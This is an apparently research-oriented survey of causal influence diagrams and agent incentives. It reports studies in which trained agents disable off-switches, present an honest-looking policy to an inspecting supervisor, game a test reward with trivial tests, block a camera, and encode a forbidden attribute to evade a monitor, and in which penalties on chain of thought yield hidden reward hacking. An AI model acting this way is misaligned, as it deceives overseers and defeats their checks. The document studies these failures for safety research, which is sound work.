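*Structural causal games*, which Lewis Hammond and colleagues formalised in 2023, extend SCIMs to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains that the usual solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) notes that an adversary in a game chooses strategically, whereas in a single-agent diagram its move is just another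 event.

Carey notes that this can change the incentive analysis in both directions. If we know that another player acts in its own interest, we can rule out some behaviour that the single-agent diagram allowed, and incentives that depend on it disappear. But other players may respond to an agent's *policy*, which creates influence that the graph doesn't show. Suppose people read reviews of how a recommender behaves and decide whether to subscribe before they see any posts. The graph has no arrow from the posts to the subscription, because the subscription comes first. Yet a recommender with a gentler policy would attract more subscribers, so its policy affects its score in a way that no single choice of posts does. Carey leaves a full analysis of incentives in games to future work.

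A game still has a fixed list of players and variables. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) translates a causal model into a more flexible formalism, in which the agents' joint actions move the world from one state to another. Each agent acts at the point set by its place in the causal order. But the translation starts from a fixed causal model, so it doesn't add variables that the original graph lacked.

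Benthall and Lujan take a modular approach in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). Their basic unit, a *structural causal decision model*, resembles a SCIM but can have open inputs, which are variables with neither a function nor a probability distribution. The output of one model can supply the open input of another. In their main example, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods, and savings connect the two. If the consumer has 100, spends 60 and earns 5% interest on the rest, the second model receives 42. One can find the best second-period choice for every possible amount of savings, then use the results to choose first-period spending.

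A *structural causal decision process* repeats such a model over time and adds a variable for how much the agent discounts the future, which may change. It can represent a relationship whose strength varies by making the varying quantity a node. Modules also let an analyst study a helper separately before attaching it. However, each repetition uses the same arrows, so the process still can't represent an agent that adds an unforeseen kind of component halfway through. The framework also covers only one agent so far, although Benthall and Lujan plan to extend it to several.

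### Systems that aren't one rational agent

In *comprehensive AI services*, a proposal by Eric Drexler, many limited systems work together, each with a short-term goal. One might supply a model of the world, another make plans and a third take decisions. In their 2019 comparison, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw each service as an agent whose output feeds into others, but acknowledge that the overall system doesn't naturally fit this view.

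Suppose one service ranks posts to maximise that day's predicted clicks, and another retrains the model that predicts clicks to fit past clicks. On Monday, the ranking service picks post A, with 0.5 predicted clicks, over the more extreme post C, with 0.3. Reading A shifts users' opinions. That evening, the retraining service learns from a few test showings that users now click on C with probability 0.7, so on Tuesday the ranking service picks C.

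Neither service can raise its own score by changing opinions, so neither has an instrumental control incentive on them, but together they push users towards more extreme posts. A diagram covering both days would show the path from Monday's posts through opinion to Tuesday's posts, but a test for incentives needs an agent whose score lies at the end of that path. A modeller could create one by treating the ranking service on both days as a single agent that maximises total predicted clicks. That agent would have the incentive, but it would misdescribe a service that optimises only for the current day.

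Everitt, Kumar and colleagues decide what counts as an agent by adopting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which treats any system as pursuing a goal if doing so predicts its behaviour well. Nothing inside the system has to correspond to the utility node. On this view, one could draw a collection of services as a single agent if it behaved like one. But one would first have to know how the collection behaves, which the diagram was supposed to help predict.

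They also say that bounded rationality, the limits on what a real system can work out, doesn't show up prominently in this kind of analysis. A chess program that looks three moves ahead won't sacrifice a piece for an advantage that appears on the fifth move, although the diagram contains the path from the sacrifice to the advantage and an optimal player would use it. Similarly, inputs designed to confuse an imperfect system can cause harmful behaviour that no optimal policy would include.

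One way to represent a limited reasoner is to keep the true graph and restrict how far the reasoner follows it. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) models reasoners whose beliefs travel only part of the way through the causal structure. The model can also make reasoning from causes to effects easier than the reverse. Under this model, a recommender that could follow only one arrow would predict a post's effect on opinion but not the resulting clicks. It would then have no reason to shift opinions for the sake of clicks, even though the true graph contains the complete path, but a later version that could follow two arrows would have such a reason.

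Benthall and Lujan include a penalty for computation in the decision problem. Their agents can choose what to remember and how much to compute, whereas a standard model of decisions under partial information assumes that the agent draws every correct inference from what it has seen. If looking one step further ahead would improve the result by 0.1 but add a penalty of 0.2 for computing time, the best choice is not to look. The agent is then optimal in a larger problem that includes its own limits. This approach accounts for worthwhile shortcuts, but not for an agent that misjudges when to think harder.

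## Whether trained systems follow the diagram

The proofs about incentives apply to an agent that maximises the score in its diagram. In practice, designers write a reward function, run a learning algorithm and deploy the resulting policy. That policy may fail to maximise that score, or it may pursue a different objective very well.

### Four algorithms and an off-switch

Early evidence of this came from research on interruptions. An operator may need to take over a robot during training, for example to keep it from driving off the road, without teaching it to avoid the operator. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent *safely interruptible* if such interruptions don't affect the behaviour it eventually learns. They showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, another standard algorithm, isn't unless it is modified. Later experimenters guessed that this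 is because Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy while following another one, whereas Sarsa estimates the value of the policy it is following.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this guess was wrong. In their model, a policy π proposes an action in each state s, and a separate rule, $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, gives the probability that a is the action carried out. An operator who blocks dangerous moves changes this rule, and so does a faulty motor. Because the rule depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's program before letting it act.

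Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows. When someone can modify actions, there are several ways to value that next state:

| Algorithm | How it values the next state | What its diagram assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | by the best action available there | nobody modifies actions |
| virtual Sarsa | by the action the policy would propose there | nobody modifies actions |
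| empirical Sarsa | by the action carried out there | modifications affect later steps, but not the present one |
| evolution strategies | not at all; it compares whole policies by their total reward | modifications affect every step |

All four algorithms aim at the same optimal policies when there are no modifications, but they solve three different problems when there are. Langlois and Everitt draw an influence diagram for each problem. The environment and the reward function are the same throughout, so designers can't work out the objective diagram from them alone.

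An agent can evade its supervisor by steering towards states where the supervisor has less control, such as those where the agent has disabled an off-switch. It can also shape its policy to look harmless under inspection. The diagram for evolution strategies allows both, the one for empirical Sarsa allows only the steering, and the one for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa allows neither.

Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small environment where the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. An honest job earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation, and aborts the task at a cost of 3 if the policy would exploit the flaw there. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it didn't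 choose. The averages below follow from these numbers, ignoring any discount for later rewards:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| evolution strategies | reality | behaves honestly | exploits | 2.7 |

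All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the policy shown. An agent that chose reality and always worked honestly would average 1.8.

Q-learning does so badly because, when the supervisor aborts an attempted exploit, the algorithm attributes the loss of 3 to "abort", the action the agent carried out. It still values reality by the best action there, exploiting, so the agent keeps going there. Empirical Sarsa values reality by the action actually carried out there, aborting, so its agent stays in the simulation. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring agents may be preferable, because their failed attempts reveal the flaw in the reward function.

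Ignoring modifications isn't always desirable. In a grid with an off-switch, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms disabled it. In another grid, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made the agent's later moves erratic. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that ignores its operator's interventions also ignores the whisky's effect on its moves. Similarly, a TI-unaware agent treats a user's correction the same way as an accident.

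Designers can separate the two cases by changing which move the agent records. If a drunk agent records the move it intended, Q-learning treats stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. If an interrupted agent records the move it was made to carry out, it still ignores the interruption. This works only when the modification depends only on the current state and what the policy proposes in that state.

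These results partly answer the complaint that diagrams have no node for an update rule, because one can sometimes draw the problem that the rule ends up solving. But the convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent keeps a table with an entry for every state-action pair and tries each pair infinitely often. Even in the small off-switch grid, virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to instability.

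### A test for decision nodes

If the learning algorithm helps determine the right diagram, modellers need a way to check the diagram against the system. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose one based on a causal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

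Their first example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the intended square with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Trying to go right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7,$$

and trying to go left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left.

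An ordinary causal influence diagram has nodes for the mouse's choice, its position and the cheese it gets. A *mechanised causal graph* adds a node for the rule behind each of these variables: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and where the cheese tends to be. Arrows between the added nodes show which rules respond to changes in other rules. The mouse's policy has arrows coming in from both of the other added nodes.

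Kenton and colleagues identify decisions and utilities by cutting effects and checking which responses remain:

- A variable is a decision if its rule adapts to the rule of something downstream, and stops adapting when the variable no longer affects anything.
- A variable is a utility if some decision rule adapts to changes in how that variable works, even when the variable no longer affects anything else.

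The mouse's choice passes the test for a decision, getting cheese passes the test for a utility, and the mouse's position passes neither. If position had no effect on getting cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means to getting cheese.

Changing a rule is different from intervening on a single event. Moving the mouse once, after it has finished learning, shows how it reacts but doesn't let it learn a new policy. To change a rule, an experimenter has to keep the change in place while the system learns again. Most trained policies are not agents by this definition, because they stay the same when their environment changes. The agent is the training process, which would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. If its heater started cooling the room, the thermostat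 wouldn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

The test exposes diagrams that miss an incentive because the modeller drew the agent too narrowly. In an *actor-critic* system, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. A modeller might treat the critic as the only agent and its accuracy as the utility. No path then runs from the critic's estimates through the state of the world to its accuracy, so the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on that state, even though the system as a whole steers the world towards reward.

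The actor and the critic are both agents by Kenton and colleagues' test, with different utilities. If an experimenter changes how the world responds to actions, the critic learns new estimates and the actor changes its choices in response. The single-agent theorems don't apply to this two-agent diagram, but they do apply to a coarser one that treats the actor and critic as a single decision-maker seeking reward. The expected incentive appears in that coarser diagram.

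The repaired recommender has a related problem if its click predictor learned from past users. A change in how people react to posts would then change the predictor, which would change the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph shows this as a chain of arrows between rules, which an ordinary diagram doesn't contain.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust graphical incentive analysis only when no rules except decision rules depend on other rules. This is a demanding condition in machine learning, where one system's output often becomes another's training data. Their guarantee of a correct diagram also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, and that experimenters can change any rule in a way the agents can learn about. This is feasible in a small simulation, but for a large language model each change could require another training run, so the test would mostly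 be a thought experiment.

### Language models with a short horizon

MONA, which trains an agent one step at a time with an overseer's approval, tests a diagram's prediction more directly. In its diagram, an action has a path to the score through the present reward, which includes the approval, but none through later states or rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for each step, so only the horizon differed. In the programming experiment, the reward for the agent's tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Over ten training runs with each method, only the ordinary agent learned to exploit this by writing trivial tests. Agents of both kinds tried such tests during training, so the difference wasn't due to the MONA agent failing to discover the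 exploit.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at programming, so the researchers had to make the task artificially difficult. They told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this prompt affected how the model explored and learned.

The loan experiment used data built so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the agent's summary. The ordinary agent scored higher than was possible without using nationality, while its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but wrote that an English teacher with identical finances had an "extremely low" disposable income.

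To confirm that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same, close to the best possible without using nationality.

One run of the same experiment shows a limit to predicting behaviour from incentives. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned *more* by mentioning nationality. An optimal agent would have mentioned it, but the ordinary agent still left it out and encoded it in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, which affected what it tried and therefore what it learned.

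The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode was meant to end when the camera detected the first box going in, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. This increased its total reward if the second box took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent with a horizon of one step and accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was a range of horizons in which it did the task without cheating.

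These experiments support the diagram's prediction in tasks simple enough for training to find the relevant strategies. They also show the drawback of the protection. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who didn't understand such a move wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems, and intend it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

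### Incentives and training pressure

The reversed penalty had little effect because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. Suppose a model cheats with probability p, which depends on a single adjustable number θ through $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and that cheating earns Δ more reward than honest work. Under the simplest policy-gradient method, the average change to θ is proportional to

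$$p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

If the model cheats half of the time, this is 0.25Δ. If it cheats one time in a thousand, this is about 0.001Δ, or 250 times smaller. The incentive in the diagram is the same in both cases, but at first training pushes the second model toward cheating far less. If the model never cheats during training, training doesn't push it toward cheating at all.

The diagram can't show this difference, because p is a property of the current policy, not of the decision problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it across several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. Such measurements could complement a diagram of the variables an optimal agent might use by showing whether training is moving a particular model towards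 using them.

Behaviour can also change while the path to reward in the diagram remains. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A model graded by a program can still gain by fooling that program, so a diagram of the task would allow for an incentive to cheat both before and after the improvement.

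### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward through shortcuts its designers didn't want. Penalising a model for what its chain of thought contains is risky because the model may learn to stop mentioning the shortcuts.

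Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put such pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

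The following diagram of the run is this report's own reading, not Google's, and treats the pressure as a penalty for shortcuts:

| Arrow | Kind | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| task → reasoning, task → solution | information links | the model sees the task throughout |
| reasoning → solution | information link | the model can use its reasoning when it writes the solution |
| solution → test score | causal | tests check the solution |
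| solution → penalty | causal | a shortcut in the solution can lower the reward |
| reasoning → penalty | causal (the extra arrow) | a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning can also lower the reward |
| test score → reward, penalty → reward | causal | the reward combines both |

Without the extra arrow, the reasoning can affect the reward only by changing the solution. The extra arrow creates the path

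$$\text{reasoning}\to\text{penalty}\to\text{reward},$$

so the model can gain by describing the same solution differently. One can predict from the graph that this is possible, but not that it will happen. The model could also have responded to the penalty by giving up shortcuts.

The functions behind the arrows determine which response scores highest. Suppose taking a shortcut gains 1 point and mentioning it loses 2. A shortcut the model mentions then scores −1, honest work scores 0, and a shortcut it doesn't mention scores 1. The unmentioned shortcut is the best response if the model can take it without writing about it, but honest work is best if the model can't carry out the shortcut without planning it in writing. The diagram has an arrow from reasoning to solution in both cases, so it doesn't show which kind of model the designers have.

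The graph also doesn't show the size of the effect, and the reported percentages are easy to misread. Suppose the features associated with hacking are proportional to the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned. By the end there would be 126 hacks, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about a tenth. The much larger fall in hacking terms would then mostly mean that the model used fewer of them when it mentioned a hack.

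Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, so the diagram lacked the extra arrow. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison resembles the test in *Discovering Agents*, since it changes the rule for the penalty and checks whether training produces a different policy. It is good evidence that the arrow mattered, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

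Removing the arrow from the reasoning to the penalty may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment in which models could solve a task only by tampering with the program that checked their answers or by reading the correct answer from it. The researchers penalised certain words or admissions in the final output, using a judge that never saw the reasoning, but the reasoning could still become less revealing. One explanation fits the diagram, since the reasoning still influences the penalty through the output. Another is that the same network writes both texts, so training it to avoid a phrase in the output may also make it avoid the phrase in the reasoning. This *spillover* could happen without any causal path from the reasoning to the penalty, and so without an incentive.

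*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result with a different kind of penalty, a KL penalty, which lowers the score when a model's outputs become too unlike those of the model it started as. Models trained with it learned to hack while their reasoning described the work as a proper solution. If the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the answer, it adds the same kind of arrow as in Google's run. Reasoning that contains an open plan to hack is unlike the original model's and lowers the reward, whereas reasoning about an honest solution doesn't.

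Developers may not know that their system has such an arrow. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. A diagram drawn from the intended design would have left the arrow out. Drawing the diagram correctly would have required checking what the training code passed to the reward function.

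### Diagrams in an agent's prompt

Researchers have also had the agents themselves use causal influence diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model draws a diagram of its task before acting. It uses functions for adding nodes and arrows, and a program checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts. The researchers convert the diagram to text and add it to the prompt, with instructions to find the current stage of the task and consider the consequences of each action. The model can revise the diagram as it learns more.

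One test asked agents to run or write harmful code in 4,050 cases. The table shows how often each model refused:

| Model | Basic prompt | Prompt stressing safety | Prompt with a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 30.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

Even with the diagram, GPT-4o completed the harmful task in 41.8% of cases. In a test of agents that operate a phone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a diagram refused 86% of the risky tasks. Two of the models completed up to 14% fewer harmless tasks, mostly because they asked for consent before reading text messages. On a third test, with more obviously harmful requests, the diagrams helped only a little more than existing safety prompts.

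This use of diagrams doesn't test the incentive theorems. The utility nodes contain the objectives the model writes down, such as helpfulness and safety, which may not be the ones training gave it. The checking program can find loops but not false or missing arrows. Some of the improvement may come just from making the model think longer about consequences. Still, the results show that a deployed language model can act differently when its prompt describes the effects of its actions differently.

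### Goals that training didn't specify

Language models complicate the view that the agent is the training process. A thermostat can't learn that its heater now cools the room, but a language model may adapt without retraining as soon as someone tells it how its surroundings have changed. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, such a model could count as an agent in its own right. It would then have its own diagram, whose utility node could differ from the one used in training.

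Suppose a MONA-trained programmer has acquired the goal of passing as many of its own tests as possible. Its training objective gives it no reason to write trivial tests, because the reward for writing tests ignores later results. But that reward also ignores how much of the problem the tests cover, so trivial tests score as well as thorough ones, and training wouldn't correct this strategy. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage.

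A trained system's goal need not be reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. These may include a representation of the reward, a goal that usually led to reward, or a set of habits with no single goal. The soundness proof still holds for a diagram of the training objective, but it doesn't show what a system with another goal would gain.

If a trained system behaves as though it had a different goal from the one in its diagram, one can still use causal influence diagrams by taking Dennett's intentional stance, as Everitt, Kumar and colleagues did in 2019. This means drawing a diagram with the goal the system appears to have and applying the same theorems. For example, the game-playing agent that ran past its coin to the end of the level is easier to predict if the utility in its diagram is reaching the end.

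In 2018, Orseau and colleagues made the stance more precise by proposing that a system is an agent if referring to an objective makes its behaviour shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that a single yes-or-no choice is too short to compress, and that a rock of the right size would count as an agent by accident. Their own definition avoids both problems because it depends on how the system would behave if its actions had different effects.

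The stance is most useful once there is enough behaviour to observe. In the original training levels, the coin was always at the far end, so a diagram with the coin as the utility predicted the same moves as a diagram with the end of the level as the utility. The agent's performance in training gave no reason to prefer either diagram. Their predictions differed only when experimenters moved the coin.
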